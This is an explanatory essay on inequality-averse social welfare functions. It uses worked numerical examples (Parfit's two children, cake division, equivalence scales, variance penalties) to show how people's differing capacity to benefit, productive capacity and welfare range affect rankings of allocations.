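# Inequality-averse welfare functions when people differ in capacity

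## What a welfare function is and how people can differ in capacity

A welfare function turns a list of people's levels of wellbeing into one number, so that someone choosing between policies or allocations can rank the outcomes from worst to best. Wellbeing, which economists mostly call "utility", is how well a person's life goes, measured on a scale that allows comparisons between people. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term "social welfare function" in 1938 to state precisely which value judgements underlie claims about economic welfare. Such functions are now common in research on income tax and climate policy, and the legal scholar Adler surveys their more recent use in health in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*.

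A welfare function takes a list of people's wellbeing levels and gives it a score, with a higher score marking a better outcome. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined parents of two children who must move either to a city, where their second child could get treatment for a serious health condition, or to a suburb, where their healthy first child would flourish. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, gave the case wellbeing numbers, which Adler and Norheim (2022) reproduce in *Prioritarianism in Practice*. In the city, the first child has a wellbeing of 20 and the second 10. In the suburb, they have 25 and 9. A welfare function compares the two moves by scoring the lists (20, 10) and (25, 9).

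A welfare function takes only wellbeing into account, a restriction that philosophers call welfarism. It is controversial. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, gives the example of a woman who claims the same pay as the men in her job because she does the same work, not mainly because lower pay would leave her worse off than they are. In a welfare function, her claim counts only to the extent that it is reflected in somebody's wellbeing.

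### The utilitarian sum and the principles for judging it

The most familiar welfare function is the utilitarian one, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. Averaging gives the same ranking if the number of people is fixed. The suburb scores 34 and the city 30, so the suburb is better. A unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever gets it, so the first child's gain of 5 outweighs the second child's loss of 1.

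To add up welfare, it is enough to be able to compare gains and losses between people, without knowing who is better off, as *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) points out. If we add 20 to both of the second child's scores, the lists become (20, 30) and (25, 29), and their sums still differ by 4. But the second child is now the better-off one, so a function that favours worse-off people requires comparisons of welfare levels.

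The Pareto principle holds that if someone gains and nobody loses, the outcome is better. By this principle, (25, 10) is better than (20, 10). It cannot settle the parents' choice, because each child does better in a different place, and it cannot settle most public policy choices, because somebody loses. The principle is weak, but not everyone accepts it. Someone who dislikes inequality enough to think (10, 10) is better than (20, 10) rejects it, because moving from (20, 10) to (10, 10) harms one child and helps neither.

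Under the transfer principle, also known as Pigou–Dalton after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving a fixed amount from a better-off to a worse-off person without reversing their order does not make the outcome worse. Going from (4, 1) to (3, 2) is such a transfer. The utilitarian sum is 5 both times, so the utilitarian function satisfies the principle. Many writers, including Adler, use a stricter version in which the transfer has to make the outcome *better*. The utilitarian function fails that version because it scores the two lists the same. Authors who report that utilitarianism violates Pigou–Dalton are using the stricter version.

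Inequality aversion is the amount of total or average wellbeing that can be given up for a more equal distribution without lowering the value of a welfare function. We can see it by finding the equal level that would be as good as a given unequal list. For (20, 10), the utilitarian answer is 15 each. If 14 each is just as good under another function, that function has some inequality aversion, because greater equality offsets the loss of 2 of the 30 units.

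Adler uses a different test, the leaky transfer, in which the better-off person loses some wellbeing and the worse-off person receives only a fraction of it. Choosing the city over the suburb is a very leaky transfer, because the first child loses 5 and the second gains 1, so four fifths is lost. On the utilitarian function, any leak makes the transfer a change for the worse. Leximin is at the other extreme. It ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, breaks ties by the next worst off, and so on. (Maximin, a simpler rule, considers only the worst-off person.) On leximin, every leaky transfer is an improvement, however little the receiver gains, provided the giver ends up above the level at which the receiver started.

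Sen finds that hard to accept. Leximin ranks (3, 2) above (4, 1), which has the same total, and likewise above (10, 1), where equality reduces the total from 11 to 5. Prioritarianism lies between these poles. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever the position of others. A prioritarian function allows small leaks but not large ones, and the threshold depends on how strongly it favours the worse off. Prioritarian parents might therefore choose either option.

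A welfare function is separable if its ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the wellbeing levels of people whom the choice leaves unaffected. This condition adds to the Pareto principle only when there are at least three people. With two, if the choice leaves one unaffected, only the other's gain or loss remains, and the Pareto principle already covers that. Suppose, then, that a grandmother lives with the family and that her wellbeing will be the same in the city as in the suburb. Under a separable function, the choice does not depend on whether her wellbeing is 5 or 50. The utilitarian sum and prioritarian functions are separable.

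A function that weights people by their rank generally allows the welfare of someone unaffected by a choice to change which option scores higher. With weights of 12 for the worst off, 2 for the middle person and 1 for the best off, the city scores 210 and the suburb 208 when the grandmother is at 50. When she is at 5, she replaces the second child as the worst off, and the suburb scores 103 to the city's 100.

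Parfit thought that the disagreement marks a real division between two ways of caring about the worse off. In a passage that Adler and Norheim quote, he illustrated the prioritarian way with people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, the second child's benefit gets extra weight because the child's own level is low, and the grandmother is irrelevant. An egalitarian who objects to some people being worse off *than others* has a reason to consider the grandmother too. Separability is also practical, because it lets an analyst leave out everyone whom a policy does not affect.

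### Dividing a cake of fixed size

The simplest setting for studying distribution is what Sen calls the "pure distribution problem", in which people divide a uniform cake of fixed size. Each person's wellbeing depends only on his or her own share and rises with it, but at a diminishing rate, so a second slice adds less than the first.

Under the utilitarian function, moving a slice of cake from one person to another raises the total if the slice would add more to the second person's wellbeing than it adds to the first's. The total is therefore highest when no such move remains. If the cake can be finely divided and everyone gets some, this means that one more crumb would add the same amount to everyone's wellbeing. Economists call the amount that one more unit would add the marginal gain. Edgeworth, in his 1879 essay *The Hedonical Calculus*, reached this solution by imagining resources being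 handed out a little at a time, with each increment going to whoever would get the most pleasure from it. He concluded that people with equal capacity for happiness should have equal shares, and that people with more capacity should have more.

Suppose two people, John and Jeremy, share six slices, and each gets 12 units of wellbeing from his first slice, 10 from his second, then 8, 6, 4 and 2. Total wellbeing is highest when each has three slices. The third slice adds 8 to each man's wellbeing, so their marginal gains are equal, and their totals are also equal at 30. Maximizing the total gives no weight to equality, but it produces equal wellbeing here because the two men benefit equally from each slice. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity".

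Now suppose Jeremy gets half as much from each slice as John does: 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The highest total, 47, now comes from giving John four slices and Jeremy two, which puts John at 36 and Jeremy at 11. To make them equal, John would get one and two-thirds slices and Jeremy four and a third. Each would then be at about 18.7, and the total would fall to a little over 37. The utilitarian division gives more cake to the man who gets more out of it, whereas equalizing their wellbeing requires the opposite. Sen's much-discussed case follows the same pattern. A disabled person gets half as much wellbeing from any income as someone else does, so maximizing the utilitarian sum gives that person less income as well.

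"Equal treatment" can mean equal concern for what the next slice would do for each man or equal concern for how each man's life goes overall. When people are alike, there is no need to choose between these readings. Sen holds that both kinds of concern carry some weight, and that utilitarianism is mistaken because it includes only the first.

Aversion to inequality of income is often confused with aversion to inequality of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* takes the case where everyone gets the same wellbeing from a given income, and each extra unit of income adds less wellbeing than the last. The utilitarian sum then favours equal incomes, and an economist who looked only at incomes would find what looks like an aversion to inequality. This reflects only the rate at which extra income loses its value to each person, and the sum still gives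 no weight to inequality of wellbeing.

### Three kinds of capacity

People can differ in three ways that matter for welfare functions, and these are easy to confuse. "Jeremy gets less out of each slice" describes only one of them.

Capacity to benefit is how much wellbeing a person gets from a given amount of resources. Edgeworth defined the person with more capacity as someone who gets both more pleasure from the same means and a larger *increase* in pleasure from the same increase in means. He conceded that a person might meet one condition without the other. For example, someone in chronic pain may be worse off than a neighbour at every level of income and yet gain more from the next hundred pounds, because it buys relief. A utilitarian would then give the money to the person in pain, because maximising total wellbeing depends on how much each person would gain from the money, not on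 how well off they already are.

Productive capacity is how much a person can produce with a given effort. In the standard model, from Mirrlees's *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971), everyone has the same preferences over consumption and working time. People differ only in *n*, the quantity of labour that a unit of their time provides, so a person who works for time *y* provides *ny*. In eight hours, someone with an *n* of 3 does three times the work of someone with an *n* of 1, but the two are equally well off if they also consume the same amount. People can therefore differ in productive capacity without differing in capacity to benefit. Differences in productive capacity raise a problem that the cake does not, because people may work less if they keep less of what they produce. How a government divides the product would then change how much there is to divide.

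Edgeworth defined capacity for work separately from capacity for pleasure, as the ability to do the same work with less fatigue, but he assumed that the two generally go together and that both "rise with evolution". He offered little evidence for this, and neither definition requires it. In Mirrlees's model, everyone has the same capacity to benefit.

Welfare range is the span between the worst and the best life that a being can have. The idea comes up mostly in comparisons between species. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* is part of an attempt by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to compare help for humans with help for farmed animals. In it, Bob Fischer defines the range at a single time, as the gap between the best and the worst state that an individual can be in, and multiplies it by lifespan to get the individual's whole "capacity for welfare". He compares individuals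 to buckets of water, some of which may hold more than others. If a human's range were 100 and a chicken's 10 (figures Fischer chose for illustration), and both ranges were symmetrical around zero, the chicken's wellbeing could never go above 5 or below −5.

We can't tell directly from a being's welfare range how much the next unit of resources would add to its welfare. A being with a narrow range could get a great deal from its first few units and nothing from any after that. A wider range also doesn't make a being matter more in itself. Fischer assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. It is also disputed whether ranges differ between species at all. Višak (2022) argues that animals of different species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive abilities.

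### Twelve units for two people

The conflict in the cake example is starker without diminishing returns. Suppose someone has 12 units of a resource to divide between two people, A and B. A gets 2 units of wellbeing from each unit of the resource and B gets 1, however much either already has.

The utilitarian sum is now highest when A gets everything, because a unit always adds more to A's wellbeing than to B's. A then reaches 24 while B stays at 0. Equal wellbeing requires giving 4 units to A and 8 to B, which puts both at 8 and lowers the total from 24 to 16. Each unit moved from A to B takes 2 from A's wellbeing and adds 1 to B's, so this is a leaky transfer in which half of the wellbeing is always lost. The Pareto principle does not rank the two divisions, because A is better off under the first and B under the second.

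Which of these two divisions to pick, or which one in between, depends on several decisions about the welfare function. The first is whether the list should record income, wellbeing, or income adjusted for need. The second is the form of inequality aversion, which may be a penalty for variance (how far people's levels spread around the average) or extra weight for the worse off. The third is how strong that aversion should be. Once these are settled, one can work out how the function treats people who differ in capacity to benefit, productive capacity or welfare range, and judge whether the results are acceptable. Where outcomes are uncertain, one must also decide whether to apply the function to each person's expected wellbeing or to the distributions that might finally result. An organisation that leaves the allocation to an automated system has to make all of these decisions in advance.

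## Choosing what to compare: income, wellbeing or income adjusted for need

Anyone who applies a welfare function must first choose which numbers to put into it. Income is what a person has to spend. Wellbeing also depends on how much the person benefits from that income, so only wellbeing levels reflect differences in capacity to benefit.

Suppose the 12 units are shared between A, who gets 2 units of wellbeing from each unit of the resource, and B, who gets 1. If we apply maximin to resources, an equal split ranks above a division that gives A 4 units and B 8, because its worst-off person has 6 units rather than 4. If we apply it to wellbeing, the ranking reverses, because the equal split gives A and B wellbeing of (12, 6) and the other division gives (8, 8). The utilitarian ranking changes too. Resources add up to 12 however we divide them, so their sum ranks all divisions equally, whereas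 the sum of wellbeing is highest when A gets everything.

Economists often have data only on income. In *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, Trannoy and Weymark (2007) restate a theorem on when that is enough to compare average wellbeing. It assumes that everyone gets the same wellbeing from a given income, and that each extra unit of income adds no more wellbeing than the last. The test adds up incomes starting from the lowest, giving the poorest person's income, then the total for the poorest two people, and so on. If every running total in one distribution is at least as high as in another, average wellbeing is at least as high too, however fast the benefit of extra income declines. Incomes of 6 and 6 pass this test against 8 and 4, since the running totals are 6 and 12 against 4 and 12. But the conclusion can fail when people differ in capacity to benefit.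 If A gets 2 units of wellbeing from each unit of income and B gets 1, giving 8 to A and 4 to B produces a total wellbeing of 20, against 18 for the equal split.

The same choice arises in medicine. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of patients in one group and 40% in another. A hospital that treats half of each group cures 40% of the first and 20% of the second. To cure 40% of both, it would have to treat half of the first group and all of the second. Manski (2025) points out in *What is the general Welfare?* that nobody can equalise both treatment rates and health outcomes across groups that respond differently, so "equity" cannot guide a decision until someone specifies what should be equal.

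### Levels, differences and ratios

Comparing people's wellbeing requires a way to measure it. In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) treat the measure as a separate function that takes a person's attributes (such as income and health) and preferences and returns a number. The welfare function determines which comparisons between these numbers must be meaningful.

We can test this on the parents' choice between the city, (20, 10), and the suburb, (25, 9), by adding 20 to every score, which moves the zero point of the wellbeing scale. Leximin, which requires only comparisons of levels, still favours the city, and the utilitarian sum, which requires only comparisons of differences, still favours the suburb.

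With the Atkinson function, by contrast, which gives extra weight to people at low levels, adding the same number to every wellbeing score can reverse the ranking. In one version, each person contributes minus 1 divided by his or her wellbeing. The city's total is −0.150 and the suburb's is −0.151, so the city is slightly better. If we add 20 to every wellbeing score, without any change in people's lives, the totals become −0.058 for the city and −0.057 for the suburb, so the suburb is better. The function depends on ratios between levels, and those are meaningless unless zero marks a real point, such as a life with nothing good or bad in it. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, therefore list the choice of a ratio scale among the value judgements that users of this function must make. Nebel explains that on such a scale, a person whose score is twice as high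 as someone else's is twice as well off, and calls it the strongest kind of scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare.

The Kolm–Pollak function, which responds to absolute gaps between people, has the opposite weakness. Its rankings stay the same if everyone's zero moves by the same amount, but they can change if the unit changes, unless the user adjusts the function's parameter to match.

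| Welfare function | What it needs to compare between people | Changes of scale that never alter its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin and leximin | Levels | Any change, the same for everyone, that keeps levels in order |
| Utilitarian sum | Differences | A new common unit, or a separate shift of zero for each person |
| Atkinson | Ratios of levels | A new common unit |
| Kolm–Pollak | Absolute gaps between levels | The same shift of zero for everyone |

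None of these functions works if each person's wellbeing is measured in a separate, arbitrary unit. If we multiply B's scores by 3, B seems to get 3 units of wellbeing from each unit of the resource, and the utilitarian function is then highest when B, instead of A, gets all 12. Yet in standard theory a person's choices show only which options that person prefers, which does not fix the unit. Choices between gambles also show how large one gain is compared with another *to the same person*, but each person's zero and unit remain arbitrary.

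### Two ways of fixing the scale

One remedy is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. In the cake example, all six slices would bring John 42 units and Jeremy 21. After rescaling, each slice adds the same fraction of the total for both men, so the utilitarian function gives them three slices each instead of four and two. In general, rescaling helps people who, like Jeremy, have little at stake in absolute terms, and hurts people who, like John, have a lot at stake. The method assumes that capacities are equal without showing that they are.

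The result also depends on which outcomes define the range. Suppose Carla would get 10 units from lunch at an Italian restaurant and 0 from a Thai one, where she is allergic to most of the menu. Dev would get 4 from the Italian restaurant and 5 from the Thai one. If those are the only options, each person's preferred restaurant scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the restaurants tie, although Carla has ten times as much at stake. Adding a steakhouse, worth 5 to Carla and −5 to Dev, who is vegetarian, breaks the tie even though it is neither person's first choice. Dev's score for the Italian restaurant rises from 0 to 0.9, and its total becomes 1.9, against 1 for the Thai restaurant. Defining the range by the best and worst lives a person could have would avoid this, though across species it would score a chicken's best life the same as a human's.

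Edgeworth proposed a different unit, the smallest difference that a person can notice. "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable," he wrote in 1881. Argenziano and Gilboa revive the idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016). They start from the fact that people can't perceive very small differences. Someone who likes sugar in coffee can't tell a cup with no sugar from a cup with one grain, or one grain from two, and so on, but can tell no sugar from a spoonful. We can count the noticeable steps between two options to measure how strongly the person prefers one to the other. Dividing each person's wellbeing by the size of their smallest noticeable difference expresses everyone's wellbeing in these steps.

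Argenziano and Gilboa support this with a theorem. Its main condition, Consistency, requires that when a choice affects only one person's goods, society prefers one option to another if and only if that person does. If one person's situation improves by exactly one threshold, or one step, the person doesn't notice, so society must be indifferent. The person would notice any larger improvement, so society must prefer it. A one-step improvement is therefore worth exactly one threshold on society's own scale, whoever receives it. As a result, when allocations differ by whole numbers of steps, society ranks them by adding up everyone's steps.

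Consistency is a stronger condition than it seems, because it requires society to be indifferent to any difference that individuals cannot perceive. A health official, for example, could not prefer to prevent a rise in blood pressure too small for the patient to feel. Counting noticeable steps also does not show that every step matters equally, since one step of pain may matter more than one step in the brightness of a lamp.

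People who notice more gain from Edgeworth's unit. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example, two colleagues want the same reserved parking space. Jim uses a wheelchair, and even two stairs make a noticeable difference to him but not to Bob, so Jim gets the space. The same reasoning gives the better of two bottles of wine to a connoisseur rather than to someone who never had the chance to develop a palate. Argenziano and Gilboa expect many readers to find that unfair, and suggest a multi-period model in which the novice can learn.

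Income raises the same difficulty. Under Weber's law, a rule of thumb from nineteenth-century psychology, the smallest noticeable change is a fixed percentage of the starting level. If one person notices a 5% change in income and another only a 10% change, the total number of noticeable steps is highest when the first person gets nearly two thirds of the money. An illness that dulled someone's responses would therefore reduce that person's share, which is Sen's objection to the utilitarian sum.

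### Adjusting income for need

Official statisticians mostly adjust income for need instead of measuring wellbeing. They divide a household's income by an equivalence scale, a number that represents how much the household needs compared with a single adult. They usually use the modified OECD scale, which experts drew up in the 1990s. It counts 1 for the first adult, 0.5 for each further adult and 0.3 for each child under 14. A couple with two young children counts as 2.1, so if their income is £42,000, statisticians treat each of them as having the same living standard as a single adult with £20,000.

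An equivalence scale is, in effect, a simple estimate of capacity to benefit. It treats a household with twice the need as getting half as much from every pound. The estimate is uncertain. Taking the square root of household size gives this family a scale of 2 and a living standard of £21,000. *Consumption Patterns, Inflation, and Household Welfare* (Pezer, Sologon and colleagues, 2025) lists other estimates, including one from European surveys that gives such a family a scale of only 1.35 and a living standard of about £31,000. A single person on £25,000 would be better off than the family by the first two scales and worse off by the third.

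Spending data show what families buy once they have children, but can't on their own show what income would make those families as well off as a childless couple. Pezer and colleagues added assumptions about preferences to estimate equivalence scales from household budgets in 23 EU countries. They found that larger households save more by sharing than the OECD scale implies. Switching scales changed measures of poverty more than measures of inequality.

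They also found that the scales fall as living standards rise. Shorrocks (2004), in *Inequality and Welfare Evaluation of Heterogeneous Income Distributions*, proved that if the scale varies with income, the choice of reference household can change whether one distribution is better than another on every standard welfare function. A constant scale avoids that problem, but it may be wrong. Apps and Rees (2020), in *Inequality Measurement and Tax/Transfer Policy*, object to dividing household income by a scale at all, arguing that it lends support to taxes and transfers that disadvantage low- to middle-income households and women who are second earners.

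### Households, persons or equivalent adults

After assigning each household a living standard, the analyst must decide how many times to count each household. A couple could count once, as a household; twice, as two persons; or 1.5 times, as its number of "equivalent adults" on the OECD scale. Decoster and Ooghe (2002), in *Weighting with individuals, equivalent individuals or not weighting at all*, use two examples to show that counting persons and counting equivalent adults each have some merit.

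One society consists of a single person and a couple whose income of 6 gives each partner a living standard of 4. Another consists of three single people, one with the same income as the first society's single person and two with incomes of 4. Living standards are identical person for person, so the two societies seem equally good. Counting persons gives that result, but counting equivalent adults generally does not. If the first society's single person has an income of 10, the average living standard per equivalent adult is 6.4 in that society and 6 in the other.

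The second example supports counting equivalent adults. A single person has an income of 5, and a couple has 15, which gives them a living standard of 10 each. Moving 3 from the couple to the single person brings everyone to 8. If we count persons, the transfer is leaky even though no money disappears, because two people lose 2 each while one gains 3, and the average living standard falls from 8.33 to 8. A function with mild inequality aversion, such as the sum of square roots, falls, while the sum of logarithms rises slightly. If we count equivalent adults, the average is 8 before and after, and any inequality-averse function of this additive kind rises.

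Shorrocks proved that the conflict is general. Under his *compensation principle*, an outcome stays equally good if people's needs change but their living standards don't. Under *equity preference*, moving money from one person to another with a higher living standard makes the outcome worse. Suppose a disabled person needs twice as much money as a neighbour to reach any given living standard, and has a slightly lower living standard. By the compensation principle, only their living standards count, and these are so close that a small gain to either person counts almost equally. But a pound raises the neighbour's living standard by twice as much. Moving a pound to the neighbour therefore improves the outcome, which contradicts equity preference. Only a function that changes abruptly where living standards are equal, such as leximin, can satisfy both principles.

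Shorrocks keeps the compensation principle for judging welfare and therefore counts persons. If transfers cost nothing, a preference for equity would require equal living standards for all, so no one could have a higher living standard than the most severely disabled people. Udo Ebert prefers to count equivalent adults, which gives a person with twice the need twice the weight. In *Equivalence Scales Reconsidered* (2003), Ebert and Moyes acknowledge that concern for equal living standards conflicts with treating individuals symmetrically. Statisticians have often counted each household once, which satisfies neither principle.

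The choice can determine whether helping a needier person counts as reducing inequality. Glewwe (1991) drew attention to this problem, noting in the subtitle of *Household equivalence scales and the measurement of inequality* that transfers from the poor to the rich could decrease inequality. In a simpler example, which reverses one from Shorrocks, three people have incomes of 2, 4 and 4. The first needs twice as much as the others, so their living standards are 1, 4 and 4. Transferring 2 units of income from the second person to the first changes the living standards to 2, 2 and 4. The neediest person's share of the total rises from 11% to 25%, but the third person's share also rises, from 44% to 50%, because the total has fallen from 9 to 8. An inequality measure that is most sensitive to the top of the distribution would therefore rise, even though the transfer left the needier person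 no better off than the giver. Counting the first person twice removes the paradox, because the weighted total is then 10 both before and after the transfer.

Decoster and Ooghe (2003) assessed a Belgian income tax reform with each method of counting and found that the results depended on the method. Counting equivalent adults also gave what they call "fanciful results" as they varied the equivalence scale. That is a practical reason to prefer counting persons, though one tax reform cannot settle a conflict between principles.

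### When people want different things

If we use an equivalence scale, we still assume that money is the only thing to divide. People also care about goods such as health, education and free time, and they disagree about how much each is worth. We might hope to avoid this disagreement by comparing two people only when one has more of every good than the other. Under a transfer principle for bundles of goods, if Ben has more of every good than Ann, moving some of his goods to her does not make the outcome worse, as long as he still has more of each afterwards.

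That seems hard to object to, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, proved that it conflicts with even a weak Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if *everyone* prefers it. Suppose that Ann likes an apple as much as three eggs, and Ben likes an egg as much as three apples. We can score Ann's bundles by counting 3 for each apple and 1 for each egg, and Ben's the other way round. These scores only rank each person's own bundles, and we never compare Ann's with Ben's. Consider four allocations:

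| Allocation | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 apples, 2 eggs | 14 apples, 8 eggs | 32 | 38 |
| X | 11 apples, 4 eggs | 13 apples, 6 eggs | 37 | 31 |
| Y | 8 apples, 14 eggs | 2 apples, 10 eggs | 38 | 32 |
| Z | 6 apples, 13 eggs | 4 apples, 11 eggs | 31 | 37 |

1. In W, Ben has more of both goods. Moving 1 apple and 2 eggs to Ann produces X, so X is at least as good as W.
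2. Ann and Ben both prefer Y to X, so Y is better than X.
3. In Y, Ann has more of both goods. Moving 2 apples and 1 egg to Ben produces Z, so Z is at least as good as Y.
4. Both prefer W to Z, so W is better than Z.

The ranking is circular, because it places W above itself. Any difference in two people's preferences, however small, is enough to construct such a case. The circle remains even if one principle takes priority and the other applies only where the first gives no ranking. The stock of goods in this example changes between X and Y. Fleurbaey and Trannoy found that the principles are compatible when the stock is fixed and there are only two people, but the conflict returns with three or more.

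One response is to give up the Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think comparisons of bundles are still useful where information about preferences is missing or where using it would be wrong, as with the price at which poor people would sell a kidney. Otherwise, the transfer principle has to change. In *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, Fleurbaey (2004) restricts it to people with identical preferences. For people whose preferences differ, he considers ways of turning a whole bundle into one number that respects its owner's preferences.

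One of these, from the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, measures a person's bundle by the percentage of the total stock that he or she would accept in exchange for it. In W, there are 24 apples and 10 eggs in all. Ann's bundle is worth 39% of that to her, and Ben's is worth 70% to him. In X, the figures are 45% and 57%. The criterion ranks allocations by their lowest figure, so it ranks X above W. Under a second criterion that Fleurbaey studies, people can also trade the goods they accept, at market prices.

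To compare all four allocations, we need to use the same yardstick for each. Suppose we ask how many pairs of one apple and one egg each person would accept in place of their bundle. Ann's bundle in W is worth 8 pairs to her and Ben's is worth 9.5 to him, so the lowest figure is 8. It is 7.75 in X, 8 in Y and 7.75 in Z. W and Y therefore tie for first place, and the ranking no longer goes in a circle. But X now ranks below W, although Ben had more of both goods than Ann in W and gave some to her. The same transfer was an improvement when the yardstick was the actual stock, which had many apples. The choice of yardstick is a value judgement, and it can decide who counts as worse off.

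Equivalent income applies this idea using money as the measure. Suppose two people each have an income of £30,000 and the same chronic illness. In good health, one would be just as content with £20,000 and the other with £27,000. Those are their equivalent incomes, and any of the welfare functions can use them. The first person counts as worse off because the illness matters more to that person, and nobody has to compare the two people's feelings to reach this conclusion. Similar calculations can include wages and hours of work.

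If income or cake is the only good, people with equal amounts have equal equivalent incomes, however much they enjoy them. So John and Jeremy would count as equally well off with three slices each. If Jeremy enjoys cake less because of an illness, his equivalent income reflects this only if the analyst counts health as a good.

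## Subtracting a penalty for variance

Once everyone's wellbeing is on a common scale, the simplest way to build in inequality aversion is to take the average and subtract something for how far people are spread around it. The usual measure of spread is the variance. To find it, we square each person's distance from the average and then average the squares. The welfare function is then

W = average − λ × variance

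where λ (lambda) sets how heavily the spread counts. At λ = 0, W is just the utilitarian average.

In the parents' choice, the city gives the children (20, 10), with an average of 15. Each child is 5 away from the average, so the variance is 25. The suburb gives them (25, 9), with an average of 17 and a variance of 64. With λ = 0.1, the city scores 12.5 and the suburb 10.6. The two tie when λ is about 0.05. There is no penalty when both children have the same level, so an option's score is also the equal level that would be as good as that option. At λ = 0.1, the city is as good as 12.5 for each child.

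To see how much each person counts, suppose that one of *n* people, with wellbeing uᵢ, gains a small amount. The average rises by 1/n of the gain. The variance changes by 2/n times the gain times that person's distance from the average. (The average has moved for everyone else too, but those effects cancel, because distances above and below the average always sum to zero.) The weight on the person's next unit is therefore

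(1/n)[1 − 2λ(uᵢ − average)]

Someone at the average has a weight of 1/n, as in the utilitarian average. The weight rises linearly the further someone is below the average and falls linearly the further they are above it. In the city, with λ = 0.1, the second child's weight is 1, twice what it would be without the penalty, and the first child's weight is 0.

The function satisfies the transfer principle, even in its stricter version. If we move an amount *t* from one person to another who is *g* worse off, W rises by 2λt(g − t)/n, which is positive for any transfer smaller than the gap. The rise depends on the gap between the two people, not on whether they are badly off or well off. For example, if four people are at 4, 8, 20 and 24, moving 1 unit from the person at 8 to the person at 4 reduces the variance from 68 to 66.5, and so does moving 1 unit from the person at 24 to the person at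 20.

Many people would want the first transfer to count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's principle of "diminishing transfers", under which a transfer has a greater impact the lower in the distribution it occurs. The variance penalty violates this principle. It suits someone who objects to the gaps between people but has no special concern about poverty.

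The meaning of λ also depends on the unit of measurement. If we divide all the children's scores by 10, the city becomes (2, 1) and the suburb (2.5, 0.9). This divides the averages by 10 but the variances by 100. With λ still at 0.1, the city scores 1.475 and the suburb 1.636, so the ranking has reversed although the children's lives are the same. Multiplying λ by 10 restores the original ranking. Adding the same number to everyone's score, by contrast, never changes the ranking.

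### When a gain to one person lowers the score

Suppose the second child is at 5 and λ is 0.1. The first child's level affects W as follows:

| First child | Second child | Average | Penalty | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.625 | 6.875 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 5.625 | 6.875 |
| 22 | 5 | 13.5 | 7.225 | 6.275 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 17.5 | 15.625 | 1.875 |

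Moving from (20, 5) to (22, 5) lowers W from 6.875 to 6.275, though one child gains and nobody loses. This violates the Pareto principle. W is also 6.875 at (10, 5), so halving the first child's wellbeing from 20 to 10 would not change W. W is lower at (30, 5) than at (5, 5).

By the weight formula, a person's weight is negative once he or she is more than 1/(2λ) above the average. With λ = 0.1 that limit is 5. At (20, 5) the first child is 7.5 above the average, so any further gain to that child lowers the score and a small loss raises it. A large gain can also lower the score if the person starts below the limit and ends well above it, as when the first child goes from 10 to 25.

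A mistake about units can make this much worse. Suppose an analyst applies the function to incomes in thousands of pounds, with an average of 35 and λ = 0.01. The limit is then £50,000 above the average, so extra income counts against an outcome only if it goes to someone with more than £85,000. If a colleague enters the same incomes in pounds without changing λ, the limit falls to £50 above the average, and extra income counts against an outcome if it goes to anyone with more than £35,050.

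The score can fall even when everyone gains. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, notes that many people would think it better, all things considered, for some to be at 2,000 and others at 1,000 than for some to be at 20 and others at 10. With equal groups and λ = 0.1, the first outcome scores −23,500 and the second 12.5. Going from (60, 30) to (80, 40) also lowers W, from 22.5 to 20. This happens because multiplying every level by k multiplies the average by k but the variance by k². A fixed λ therefore makes the function more averse to a given proportional inequality as people become better off, which is the opposite of what someone worried about poverty would want.

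### When someone unaffected changes the ranking

The variance penalty is not separable either. Suppose two people could be at (10, 10) or (16, 7), and a third person is at the same level whichever option we choose. With λ = 0.1, the scores are:

| Third person's level | Score with (10, 10) | Score with (16, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 11.11 | 11.38 |

The equal option is better if the third person is at 10, and the unequal one is better if the third person is at 20. The ranking switches at 16 because (16, 7) has a larger total, which raises the average of the three by 1. The higher average is closer to a third person at 20, which reduces that person's contribution to the variance, and further from a third person at 10, which increases it. If the two options had the same total, the third person's level would not affect the ranking.

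An egalitarian might accept this, as with the grandmother in the parents' choice. *Equality versus Priority* (Broome 2015) uses separability to distinguish the two views about the worse off: prioritarian value functions, unlike egalitarian ones, are sums of separate terms for each person. But the explanation above is a strange reason for preferring (16, 7). The person at 7 is further behind both of the others than they would be at 10, and only the change in the average makes up for it.

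### Subtracting the standard deviation instead

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same unit as wellbeing. If we subtract *k* times the standard deviation from the average, doubling everyone's score doubles both terms and leaves the ranking unchanged. The parents would choose the city if *k* were more than two thirds, whatever the unit.

In *Distributive justice*, a critique of the utilitarian theory of distribution, Rescher (1967) proposed an "effective average" that subtracts a penalty for unequal utilities. Later writers usually define it as the average minus half the standard deviation. In one of Rescher's examples, quoted in Gilbert's *Utilitarianism and distributive justice* (1973), one scheme gives three people 3 units of utility each, and another gives them 2, 2 and 6. The second has the greater total, 10 against 9, but the first is better for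 two of the three people. Rescher concluded that "the greatest good of the greatest number" combines two criteria that can conflict, so it does not settle which scheme is better. The effective average favors the first scheme, at 3 against about 2.4 for the second.

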